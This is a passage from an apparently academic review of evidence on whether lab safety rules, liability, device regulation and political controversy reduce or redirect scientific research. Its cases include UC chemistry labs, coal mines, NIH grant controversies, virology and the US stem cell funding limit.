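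After 2008 the wet labs published 0.28 fewer papers a year than the calculation predicts they would have without the fire and the new rules. The prediction was 8.89 papers, so the fall is about 3 percent. The standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) is 0.488, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of

−0.279 ± 1.96 × 0.488, or about −1.24 to +0.68 papers a year.

Dividing this by 8.89 gives a range from a 14 percent fall to an 8 percent rise. Chemistry World's *Research productivity is not a hostage to good safety in the lab* reported that the study "debunks" the view of safety as a tax on research. That is too strong, because a 14 percent loss is still possible, although a small effect fits the data best. Such a loss would be close to the drop of about 15 percent that Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler found in a lab's publications after it unexpectedly lost equipment.

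At UCLA alone, where the rules tightened first, the estimated fall is 0.002 papers a year. But this estimate uses far fewer labs, and its margin of error is about two papers either way, more than a quarter of an average lab's output. Across the whole university, the number of highly cited papers also hardly changed.

The study may understate the effect of the rules because it treats every year from 2009 as a year under them, although the Davis campus did not greatly increase training and inspections until after the 2012 settlement. A loss of 5.5 percent confined to the last five years would average about 3 percent over all nine. The yearly estimates dip slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recover, as one would expect if labs needed time to learn new routines, but none of those dips is statistically significant.

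The comparison with dry labs could bias the estimate in either direction. Dry labs' output rose from about 6.3 papers a year to 9.2. If cheaper computing caused some of that growth, wet labs would have fallen behind even without new rules, and the 3 percent figure would overstate the harm. But some theorists depend on experimenters for data and joint papers. If delays in wet labs also reduced dry labs' output, the figure would understate the harm.

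Galasso and colleagues found no relative fall in wet labs' output at other American universities, whether large or small. This is a weaker test of strict rules because the settlement did not bind those universities, but it suggests that profession-wide alarm about the fire did not noticeably shrink experimental chemistry.

### Safer chemicals in the riskiest labs

The team checked whether chemists changed what they worked on by looking up the official hazard labels of compounds mentioned in UCLA papers. Among the 42 wet labs whose heads had stayed at UCLA throughout, it compared the eight that had relied most on dangerous chemicals before the fire with the other 34.

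Relative to the others, the eight labs published 1.2 fewer papers a year that mentioned dangerous chemicals. Most of the drop was in papers on flammable chemicals, which fell by 0.97 a year. The eight labs' chance of using a dangerous compound that no one at UCLA had used before also fell, by 17 percentage points in a given year, or about 40 percent of the average. Neither their use of unfamiliar safe compounds nor their total output changed significantly.

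There were only eight labs, so one or two professors changing interests could account for much of this. The confidence interval for flammable chemicals runs from 1.9 fewer papers a year to almost no change. Still, the fire fits the pattern better than the main rival explanation, the "green chemistry" movement that was spreading at the time. That movement mainly targets chemicals that harm the environment, and the labs did not significantly reduce their use of those.

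The team also used a language model to compare the abstracts of each lab's papers with its work before the fire. The eight labs did not change their subjects much overall, but their papers that relied mostly on dangerous compounds became more similar to their older work. The labs seem to have kept their riskiest experiments to chemistry they already knew. Unfamiliar compounds may lead to new reactions, so this could be a loss that a count of papers would not show. The shift away from flammable chemicals faded after 2015.

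### When safety work costs research

Galasso and colleagues use a small model to explain how safety rules could lower research, raise it or leave it alone. A professor chooses an amount of research effort, r, and an amount of safety effort, s. The benefit is

r − δ(1 − s),

where 1 − s is the risk that remains and δ is what the professor expects accidents to cost, including lawsuits, lost reputation and harm to staff. The cost of the effort is

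s²/2 + r²/2 + ρsr.

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more burdensome than the last. The symbol ρ measures how much safety work hampers research. It is positive if safety work mainly takes time away from experiments, and negative if it mainly helps research, for example by preventing interruptions or attracting good students.

The professor adds effort of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

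- Research: 1 = r + ρs, so r = 1 − ρs
- Safety: δ = s + ρr, so s = δ − ρr

Putting the expression for s into the one for r gives r = 1 − ρδ + ρ²r, and therefore

r = (1 − ρδ)/(1 − ρ²).

Similarly, s = (δ − ρ)/(1 − ρ²). Both formulas hold only if δ is larger than ρ. Otherwise the professor does no safety work.

Suppose a prosecution doubles δ from 0.3 to 0.6. In the table, r is an index of how much research a lab does. It equals 1 if safety work neither helps nor hampers the research, and it can exceed 1.

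| ρ | Research before | Research after | Change in research | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.917 | −6% | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| −0.2 | 1.104 | 1.167 | +6% | 0.52 to 0.83 |

Safety effort rises in every row, but research falls only if ρ is positive. If δ doubled in this way at the University of California, the estimated 3 percent fall would imply a ρ of about 0.1. An effect near zero could mean that safety and research hardly interact, or that the lost hours and the benefits roughly cancel out. Galasso and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely but cannot show it.

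The model also implies that a uniform safety rule reduces research most in the safer labs. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the university requires every lab to reach a safety effort of 0.5. Research then falls to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 everywhere. A dangerous lab, with a δ of 0.6, loses only 2 percent of its research because it was already doing a lot of safety work, while a safer lab, with a δ of 0.3, was doing little and loses 8 percent. Heavier liability, by contrast, reduces research more in dangerous labs because accidents are more likely there. A university can avoid some of the waste from uniform rules by requiring more safety effort from more hazardous labs, and UCLA inspected its most hazardous labs twice as often as the rest.

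### Mines and inspected workplaces

The loss is clearer in coal mining. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) examines how American mines responded between 2000 and 2014 when an accident at another mine in the same state killed at least five people. In the second year after such an accident, the other mines in the state produced 11 percent less coal per hour of work. Their rate of less severe accidents fell by 18 percent and their rate of deaths by 80 percent.

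These mines did not receive more inspections, so their owners were probably reacting to public anger and the fear of heavier penalties. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41 percent, which suggests that mines put more effort into supervision. When a mine had a single death of its own, inspectors visited more often but its productivity did not fall significantly, so in this industry fear seems to have reduced output more than inspections did.

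Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued the lost output at $4.84 per hour worked and the added safety at $1.93, assuming each life saved was worth $6.5 million. By their method, the two would be equal only if a life were worth about $18 million. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found a smaller loss after regulators cited coal mines for "flagrant" violations. Injuries fell by 20 percent and productivity by 6 percent, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

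California's workplace inspectors chose some workplaces at random, which makes it possible to separate the effect of inspections from the effect of the alarm that follows an accident. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the inspectors could have chosen but did not. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower compensation costs, and that the team found no loss of sales, jobs or wages.

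A federal lottery selected workplaces for inspection from 13,251 of the country's more dangerous ones. According to Arnold Ventures, a funder of the research, being selected reduced serious injuries by 3 percent, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and had no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival. About a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of the others were inspected within three years, so the comparison understates the effect of an inspection. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction.

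These are the best-designed studies of the subject, but they tested the enforcement of existing rules. An inspection can cost a firm little even if the rule being enforced is expensive to follow.

### Implants and lighter device rules

Fear of lawsuits reduced invention in medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants that had failed in many patients, went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Fearing similar lawsuits, many other suppliers stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant. Galasso and Luo (2019) found in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to patents on other medical devices, even when they excluded jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits.

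The suppliers lost little by leaving the implant market. Suppose a chemical company earns $100,000 a year from implant makers and faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $50 million judgment. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year, so it is better off not selling to them, even if the implants are worth far more than that to patients. The suppliers had plenty of other customers, so polymer patenting did not fall.

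In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or making. Patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract the injuries those devices might have caused.

Liability doesn't usually lower research output. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American firms with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research, possibly because they were looking for safer designs. Galasso and Luo later studied lawsuits over medical devices in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*. They found that firms launched fewer new products of the kind involved but did not patent less, and seemed to develop safer devices.

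The rules for approving devices can matter even more than lawsuits. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. In one survey, mostly of young firms, approval of a high-risk Class III device cost an average of $75 million, usually including clinical trials. Clearance for a Class II device, which the maker must show is equivalent to one already on sale, cost $24 million. Most makers of Class I devices only register their factories.

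Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that after the FDA moved 12 established types of device from Class III to the less strictly regulated Class II, patents and applications for new devices rose by at least 140 percent relative to similar devices. Firms with the least experience of FDA approval increased their applications by about 850 percent, and the most experienced by about 50 percent. This difference supports the complaint of Ng and Sacks that expensive rules protect established companies. Serious injuries did not change significantly, although Rogers's preferred estimate points to more hospital admissions.

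Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on patents, which was not significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Hospital admissions linked to these devices fell by 61 to 71 percent, which Rogers attributes to liability. Makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by pointing to their FDA clearance, but they lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I. Large firms, which had the most to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones. The devices deregulated in a later round, in 2015, had already lost the defence, and their safety did not improve.

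Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution questioned the safety result in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study. He points out that the FDA's injury database began to include reports from hospitals, distributors and manufacturers at different dates between 1991 and 1996, and that the FDA moved many of the devices at around that time. Rogers replies that the lack of any improvement after 2015 makes a reporting error unlikely. But the reporting rules had settled long before 2015, so that result fits Fiedler's explanation equally well.

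Rogers also found that moving a device type from Class III to Class II tended to improve its safety record if the type was more than about 30 years old, and to worsen it if the type was newer. Makers of an old device already know most of the ways it can fail.

### Why the results differ

The size of the burden explains much of the difference. A chemist who spends 40 hours a year on safety classes and forms gives up 2 percent of a 2,000-hour working year and can make up some of that time elsewhere, but a small company that needs $75 million before it can sell anything may never start.

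The effect also depends on whether people can work around the restriction. Some UCLA chemists turned to less flammable compounds and published about as much as before. Most American implant makers had no other source of the polymers they needed, and their implant patenting fell more than that of foreign firms, which could buy from other suppliers.

Differences in how output is measured may explain part of the contrast with mining. Coal output per hour falls as soon as a miner stops digging to check the roof, but a professor can replace one slow, dangerous project with two easy ones and publish more papers. The two results may also be compatible, since an 11 percent fall is within the margin of error of the University of California estimate.

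The university also made compliance easier. It paid for protective equipment, simplified its forms and hired safety inspectors who had worked in research, some with doctorates in chemistry. A company facing a new rule usually pays for such measures itself.

Finally, UCLA started from a low safety standard. Putting on a lab coat or moving a cabinet out from under a safety shower takes almost no research time, and a field that has already made such easy improvements would probably lose more from further rules.

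## Do scientists drop topics because they fear controversy?

Implant suppliers and mine owners acted out of fear, but they had a lot of money to lose. Scientists may avoid a subject even when they risk only public criticism. This is hard to study because research that nobody starts leaves no record. The fullest evidence comes from a political attack on American health research in 2003, in which no scientist lost a grant.

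### The grants that Congress questioned

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. At a hearing that October, members of Congress asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to justify those grants and five others. A committee employee then sent the agency the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of these grants paid for research on sexual behaviour, drug use and other topics related to HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. Republicans apologised for the mistake, but Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on the list and told Congress in January 2004 that all the studies were sound.

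In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner studied what the researchers did next. Kempner interviewed 30 of them for about an hour each and used their answers to design a survey for all 162 researchers involved. Eighty-two completed it in 2006.

| What researchers said they did because of the controversy | Share of the 82 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Removed contentious words from later NIH applications | 51% | 42 |
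| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% | 6 |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% | 14 |
| Changed jobs or left the country | 5% | 4 |

Kempner writes in the summary that a quarter of the researchers eliminated whole topics, but that figure combines those who reframed studies with those who dropped them. The topics they avoided included condom use, abortion, childhood sexual abuse and the sexual health of adolescents. Of the four who made larger changes, two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one continued the same research abroad, and one left academic research.

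Most respondents (71 percent) agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, but only a third thought their own chances of NIH funding had fallen. Kempner attributes this to their expectation that self-censorship would protect them. All but eight had already applied to the NIH again.

The attack also strengthened some researchers' resolve. About 10 percent felt pride on learning that they were on the list, and another 37 percent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some called being listed a badge of honour and a reason to finish the work and publicise it widely. But these researchers also censored themselves, so a scientist can become more committed to a subject while becoming more careful about naming it.

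### Disguise and abandonment

The 24 percent of respondents who reframed or dropped studies matter more for the direction of research than the 51 percent who changed their wording. One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". If that study recruits the same women and asks them the same questions, the new wording doesn't change what researchers learn. Dropping a study does, and so does reframing it, as when one researcher gave up studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to married heterosexual couples. The boundary between rewording and reframing is not always clear, though. NIH staff often recommended the new wording, and one researcher said that following such advice could amount to doing a different project.

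Disguising research also makes the field harder to measure. Kempner could not use the NIH's database to check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen, because researchers had removed the words anyone would search for. The same problem returned on a larger scale in 2025, when the NIH told staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from awards that did not support such activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed projects that the agency's software had classed as minority health research. The label stayed on 99.4 percent of projects whose summaries were unchanged, but on only 15.7 percent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The latter projects kept their funding, so the official totals would have shown research disappearing when it had not. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries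 of 70 projects that had stopped naming a group, and found that 49 had recast an aim concerning that group. Some of those projects may really have changed, but it is impossible to tell which from the edited summaries.

### Testing Kempner's result

About half of the researchers did not reply. If none of them dropped a study, the share of researchers who did is 14 out of 162, or 9 percent. If all of them did, it is 58 percent. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but Kempner could not tell whether the replies overstated or understated it. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk. The survey also missed students and junior researchers who had seen the attack and avoided the subject from the start.

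Respondents were recalling events from two or three years earlier. Scientists often drop projects, and someone who remembers a frightening controversy may blame it for a decision that a weak proposal or a new job would have caused anyway. Kempner had no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been attacked, and says the study cannot show cause. The attack also threatened funding, since two more votes could have led to the loss of five grants.

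The controversy concerned morality and waste, and people may react differently to a charge of danger. Changing a few words is unlikely to help a virologist, because a safety committee reads the methods and can see which virus the ferrets will receive. A larger share of those who react might therefore abandon the work. But scientists can add safeguards, which may make a charge of danger easier to answer than a charge of immorality.

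In early 2025 American newspapers published lists of words that federal agencies were using to screen research, among them "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis". *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) used 28,081 economics working papers from 2020 to mid-2026 to compare universities that depend heavily on federal money with those that depend on it less. At the more dependent universities, the share of papers that used a flagged word while discussing gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points relative to the others. About 11 percent of all the papers did this, so the drop is nearly a quarter.

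About half of the drop came from papers whose main question concerned one of these subjects, which suggests that some economists changed topics as well as words. But neither half is statistically significant alone, and this calculation would count an economist who kept the topic but removed every flagged word the same as one who dropped the topic. The result is also weaker and no longer significant when the team classifies authors by their own university instead of by the universities of all a paper's authors. The more dependent universities did not produce noticeably fewer papers than the others, so any effect was on the direction of research and not its rate.

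The government was also cancelling grants, so these economists were responding to more than criticism. Still, the drop also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal money, and Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains it better than lost funding does. They found no clear difference between senior and junior economists. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, based on a 2021 survey of 470 professors, likewise found that tenured professors censored themselves as much as untenured ones. A secure job evidently does not remove the fear, perhaps because senior scientists have laboratories to fund and reputations to lose.

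### Biologists who feared misuse

There is less evidence about safety itself. In 2007 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science asked biologists whether they had changed their research because terrorists might misuse it. At the time, the select agent laws restricted some germs, but no federal rule covered such research in general. According to the council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), 260 of the 1,744 people who answered the question, or 15 percent, said they had changed their research.

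Most of the changes were small. Detailed results from the National Academies, the council's parent body, show that 9 percent had limited their conversations about their work, 4 percent had decided against a particular project, and 3 percent had left an area altogether. Even this was more than most specialists expected at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in 2008, where 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten American biologists had changed anything.

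The team emailed 10,000 people and only about 16 percent finished the survey, so the percentages may be far too high for biologists in general. The 69 people who gave up a project are 0.7 percent of everyone invited, which is the minimum share for that group if their answers were accurate. A more recent survey also suggests that warnings don't worry most biologists much. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) surveyed 127 researchers at a leading American university who alter DNA or RNA in cells, viruses or living organisms. Most felt responsible for managing the risks but fell short of official guidance.

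### Virologists after the pandemic

The covid pandemic put virologists under much heavier public pressure. In a 2023 *New York Times* article reprinted by the NZ Herald, nearly two dozen of them described researchers backing away from sensitive experiments that the rules still permitted. The most detailed account comes from Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University, who proposed in 2018 to give ferrets H7N9 bird flu with mutations that might help it spread. H7N9 had killed about 40 percent of the people it was known to have infected. An expert panel recommended the project for funding, and in early 2020 the government's special committee for such experiments was satisfied, apart from needing a few clarifications.

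Sutton says that an NIH official then told him by telephone that the agency would not pay for the ferret work, citing the controversy in the news. The NIH says that the proposal needed further review and arrived near the end of a busy financial year. In 2021 the agency funded a substitute, in which Sutton put the mutations into a weakened virus and studied it in a dish. He considered this safer but less informative, and told the reporters that he has since "stopped dreaming up" gain-of-function experiments.

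This account shows how controversy can redirect research without a new rule, first when a funder becomes nervous and then when a scientist stops asking. But Sutton blames the cost of dealing with regulations, and Anice Lowen, a flu researcher at Emory University, said that colleagues were backing away because they expected delays and paperwork. Controversy may have made officials slower and more cautious, but the review system dates from 2017. The article also describes a $125 million programme to collect animal viruses that was cancelled after two senators demanded that it stop. The scientists on that programme lost their funding but had not censored themselves.

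Two dozen accounts cannot show how common the retreat was, because reporters look for people with something to tell and are likely to leave out those who carried on as usual. An earlier survey about the select agent rules, published in 2006, shows how misleading such a group can be. All 28 scientists who answered it said that they had eliminated at least one project because of the rules. In the larger survey of 2007, only 24 percent of the people who had worked with select agents reported any change to their research, though that question concerned fear of misuse and not the rules. Later accounts are no clearer. The ASM warned in July 2025 that the NIH was threatening to drive researchers out of scientific fields, but by then a funding halt was in force.

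### When restraint is justified

Scientists may have been right to drop some of the experiments. Lipsitch told the reporters that he could not complain when political criticism he considered legitimate influenced funding agencies, since they were spending taxpayers' money. Many virologists partly agree. *Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 statement defending the field, concedes that the risks of some experiments outweigh the benefits and that there should be ways to prevent them. A scientist who runs a dangerous experiment gets the credit for the paper while everyone shares the risk of an outbreak, so without pressure there would probably be too many such experiments.

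Clark and colleagues show that scientists often suppress research for well-meaning reasons. Some want to protect their own reputations, but others want to shield a colleague from trouble or prevent harm to the public. They cite a survey of US faculty in which 34 percent had felt pressure from peers to avoid controversial research. They think it can be reasonable to weigh harm before publishing if the danger is extreme, tangible and scientifically demonstrable, such as a pandemic or nuclear war. They are much more sceptical of vague claims that a finding might hurt somebody, partly because some evidence suggests that people overestimate the harm research does and underestimate its benefits. They propose comparing scientists' forecasts of harm with what later happens, and asking whether something milder than censorship would reduce the risk just as well.

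*How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, describes an old disagreement over whether scientists should judge the social effects of their work. The philosophers Heather Douglas and T. Y. Branch argue that scientists are as responsible as anyone else for the effects they can foresee. The sociologist Edward Shils replied to an earlier version of this argument that scientists have neither the training nor the legitimate role to make such judgements. His objection applies to excessive caution as well as to recklessness, since a biologist who quietly drops a vaccine project, even with good intentions, also makes a decision for the public without consulting it.

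### Telling a harmful chill from a wanted one

American courts worry most about a chilling effect when a law is too broad, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. A similar test for research is whether a well-informed reviewer, with nothing to fear from the controversy, would have refused the project that the scientist dropped. If so, the deterrence did what it should. If the reviewer would have approved the project, with or without an extra safeguard, the deterrence did harm.

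Suppose that scientists plan 100 projects, of which such a reviewer would refuse ten. One controversy leads them to drop eight of the dangerous projects and nine of the 90 others. A different controversy leads them to drop three of the dangerous ones and 27 of the others. Let H be the expected harm from a dangerous project, after subtracting its benefits, and B the expected benefit of an acceptable one. The chill does more good than harm if

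- in the first case, 8H > 9B, or H > 1.1B
- in the second case, 3H > 27B, or H > 9B.

In the second case scientists dropped 30 percent of the dangerous projects and 30 percent of the others, so fear made them no more likely to drop the dangerous ones. Losing both could still be worthwhile if the danger were as great as Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher estimates imply. But a review that stopped only the ten dangerous projects would do better in both cases. Fear is a poor guide to which projects are dangerous because scientists respond to the risk to their own careers, which depends on what is in the news.

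By this test, the chilling effect Kempner described was almost entirely harmful. Nobody had argued that research such as interviews with sex workers could start an epidemic, and the NIH's reviewers had approved every study. People who thought the research immoral would disagree, but they would be disputing the reviewers' standards rather than the safety of the work.

The 2007 survey is harder to judge. Of the biologists who considered their research open to misuse, 38 percent had changed something, compared with 11 percent of the others. This suggests that caution was greatest where it was most needed. But because the others were a much larger group, they included about 127 people who made changes, compared with 81 among those who saw a risk of misuse. Some of the 127 may have been overcautious, while others may have called their work harmless because they had already given up the risky part.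 The National Research Council could not tell whether biologists were acting responsibly or overreacting, for example by excluding foreigners from their laboratories.

The loss of Sutton's ferret study was harmful if the government committee judged the study correctly, but desirable if Lipsitch is right that such work rarely justifies its risk. Another virologist in the *New York Times* article has a stronger complaint. He proposed adding a mutation to a weakened form of the 2020 coronavirus when viruses with that mutation were already making thousands of people ill every day. The experiment seems unlikely to have added much danger, yet the proposal waited more than a year while officials considered whether it was gain-of-function research. Independent reviewers could rate a large sample of such shelved proposals without knowing which ones scientists had abandoned, but nobody seems to have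 tried this.

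## Do restrictions send research and researchers elsewhere?

A scientist who cannot do a project at home may drop it, find another funder or take it to another country. The best-measured case is President George W. Bush's August 2001 limit on federal money for research with human embryonic stem cells. Bush imposed it for moral rather than safety reasons, because obtaining the cells normally destroys a human embryo and he did not want taxpayers' money to encourage that. But a scientist who loses a grant has much the same choices whatever the reason, and this limit affected one field in one country while similar fields carried on as before.

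### What the limit allowed

Stem cells can renew themselves and turn into specialised cells. Embryonic stem cells, taken from embryos a few days old, can become any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so scientists hoped to use them against diseases such as Parkinson's. James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The company Geron paid for the work because Congress had barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered to fund research on cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that others had created with private money. George W. Bush took office before the NIH had made any such grants.

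Bush's policy allowed federal money only for stem cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with state or private money, but those who also held federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work strictly apart, often in separate laboratories. Bush had said that more than 60 lines would qualify. Five years later only 21 did, according to Aaron Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006), and scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in treatments. (This Levine is a policy researcher, not the economist who studied workplace inspections.) President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

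The policy was more restrictive than the NIH's 2000 plan, but it produced the first federal grants for the field. Estimates of what the field lost depend on what scientists would otherwise have received.

### Two verdicts on American output

Furman, Murray and Stern (*Growing Stem Cells*, 2012) found that American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 percent below its expected level after the policy. They counted the later papers that cited 16 important early ones, reasoning that new work in the field would almost always build on at least one of them. For comparison, they did the same with 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered that field at about the same time, and no similar policy affected it.

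The study then compared American output with foreign output in each field, before and after 2001. Suppose, with invented figures, that Americans and foreigners each published 50 papers a year in both fields before the policy. Afterwards each group publishes 200 papers on RNA interference, but in stem cells Americans publish 60 and foreigners 150. Relative to the comparison field, American stem cell output is

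(60 ÷ 150) ÷ (200 ÷ 200) = 0.4,

or 60 percent below the expected level.

The actual shortfall was 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Authors at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

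Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded instead that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research on human embryonic stem cells. They found 1,847 papers on these cells from 1999 to 2010 by searching titles and abstracts. The United States accounted for 34 percent of these papers, compared with 31 percent of other stem cell research and 34 percent of research on RNA interference.

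Part of the disagreement comes from the period measured. Vakili and colleagues count only 42 papers in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, about a third of them by Americans. If Americans had written none of the 42, their share of all 1,847 papers would have been less than one percentage point lower. An average over the whole decade therefore barely reflects the years in which Furman and colleagues found the deepest loss. Vakili and colleagues also describe an early lag, which they think lasted until state money arrived in 2005.

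The definition of the field matters even more. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, searched for papers by keyword and found that the American share rose after 2001. They cite Peter Löser and colleagues' explanation that American performance seems to decline when the field is defined as papers that cite Thomson's discovery, but not when it is defined as papers that create or use human embryonic stem cells. The first definition may include papers on mouse cells that cite Thomson but use no human cells.

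| | Furman and colleagues | Vakili and colleagues | Moon and Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers counted | Those citing 16 early papers | 1,847 on the cells themselves | 993 found by keyword |
| Last year | 2007 | 2010 | 2008 |
| Main comparison | American against foreign output, before and after 2001 | American share over the whole period | American share in three successive periods |
| Result for the United States | 59% below expected in 2002–03, 29% in 2004–07 | 34%, against 31% and 34% in comparison fields | Share rose from 22% to 31%, but fell from 47% to 34% in RNA interference |

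Moon and Cho's figures would even suggest that the limit helped American science, which is hard to believe. The starting share of 22 percent is a poor baseline because it is based on only 14 papers with American authors.

Furman and colleagues' estimate has problems too. The shortfall was already 51 percent in 2001, but by their reckoning papers appear six months to a year after a project starts, so most of that year's papers must have come from projects begun before Bush's announcement in August. They attribute the early shortfall to uncertainty after the 2000 election. The shortfall may also reflect foreign laboratories catching up.

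The limit may also have encouraged foreign research. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people said that American reluctance had made the field a good one to enter. If 50 of the 150 foreign papers in the invented example existed only because of the American limit, the 60 American papers should be compared with 100 foreign papers, and the shortfall would be 40 percent instead of 60 percent.

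Other stem cell research is also a doubtful comparison field, because the same laboratories often did both kinds of work. When Furman and colleagues used it, they found a significant American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They had worried that scientists would switch into this other work, which would exaggerate the loss. But Blomfield and Vakili (2023), in *Incentivizing Effort Allocation Through Resource Allocation*, found that the limit also reduced American scientists' output in other stem cell work, especially among the most able scientists. If they are right, the limit caused a loss in both fields, which a comparison of the similar shares of 34 and 31 percent would miss. This is a reason to doubt the 2015 finding of no overall effect, and it comes from work by one of the scholars who reported that finding.

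American research probably fell behind for several years, though it is uncertain how far. By the end of the decade, its share was about what one would expect based on similar fields.

### Shifts within the field

The policy most discouraged the creation of new cell lines, which federal money could not support. According to Moon and Cho, the American share of this work fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, then rose to 27 percent in 2006–2008. Over the same periods, the American share of research on how the cells turn into other types, which scientists could do with the approved lines, rose from 25 percent to 32 percent and then to 33 percent.

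The figures for new lines rest on very little data. Americans contributed to two papers in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third, so the fall from 25 to 14 percent is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with the whole field is stronger evidence. The American share there was more than twice as high as the 14 percent in the same years, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

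Four of those five papers from 2002 to 2005 had foreign partners. Over the whole period, 70 percent of American papers on creating cell lines had foreign partners, compared with 37 percent of those on how the cells specialise and 23 percent of those on RNA interference. A joint project can get round a restriction if the foreign laboratory creates the cells and the American one does work that its funders allow. The resulting paper counts for both countries, so the American share can recover even if the disputed experiments now take place abroad.

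Vakili and colleagues found that Americans in the field worked with partners from permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners from restrictive ones, against 1.5 times in the comparison fields. Permissive countries produced 54 percent of the field's research and restrictive countries 11 percent, a ratio of 4.9. In the comparison fields that ratio was about 1.5. Americans may therefore have been choosing partners roughly in proportion to where the research was done, rather than seeking looser rules. The large share of joint papers on new lines is better evidence that they used partnerships to avoid the limit.

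Research also concentrated in the states that funded it. In November 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cell research over ten years, and several other states started smaller programmes. Vakili and colleagues compared five states that began funding in 2005 or 2006 with two that began later and with the states that never did. Publications followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007, then rose quickly in the early group and fell in the states that never funded the research. California eventually accounted for 30 percent of American publications in the field and Massachusetts for 12 percent.

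These states already had strong universities and biotechnology companies, which may also have attracted private donors. State money cannot have started the national recovery that Furman and colleagues date to 2004, because New Jersey made the first state research grants in December 2005. Donors and foreign partners probably helped before the states did, which would explain why famous universities recovered first.

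### Did the scientists move?

Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist, left San Francisco for Britain in 2001, and many Americans feared that others would follow. He had made his decision before Bush announced the policy, and cited political uncertainty as a main reason.

In the autumn of 2005 Levine surveyed 365 American stem cell scientists, most of whom used or expected to use human embryonic cells. A few months later he put similar questions to 1,029 biomedical researchers in less disputed fields. The heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, according to extracts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). About 34 percent of the stem cell scientists' offers came from California, compared with 11 percent of the other researchers'.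 California had not yet made any grants under its new programme, so the promise of money was already attracting interest.

Job offers do not show that scientists left, and scientists in any fashionable field get more of them. Levine also asked about plans to move, and 34 percent of the stem cell laboratory heads thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 percent of the others. Among stem cell scientists, working in a state with restrictive laws was associated with a score 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale of likelihood to leave, after allowing for age, tenure and the greater inclination of all scientists in those states to move. Yet when Levine asked what would matter most in a move, 37 percent of laboratory heads chose good collaborators and only 15 percent chose state funding.

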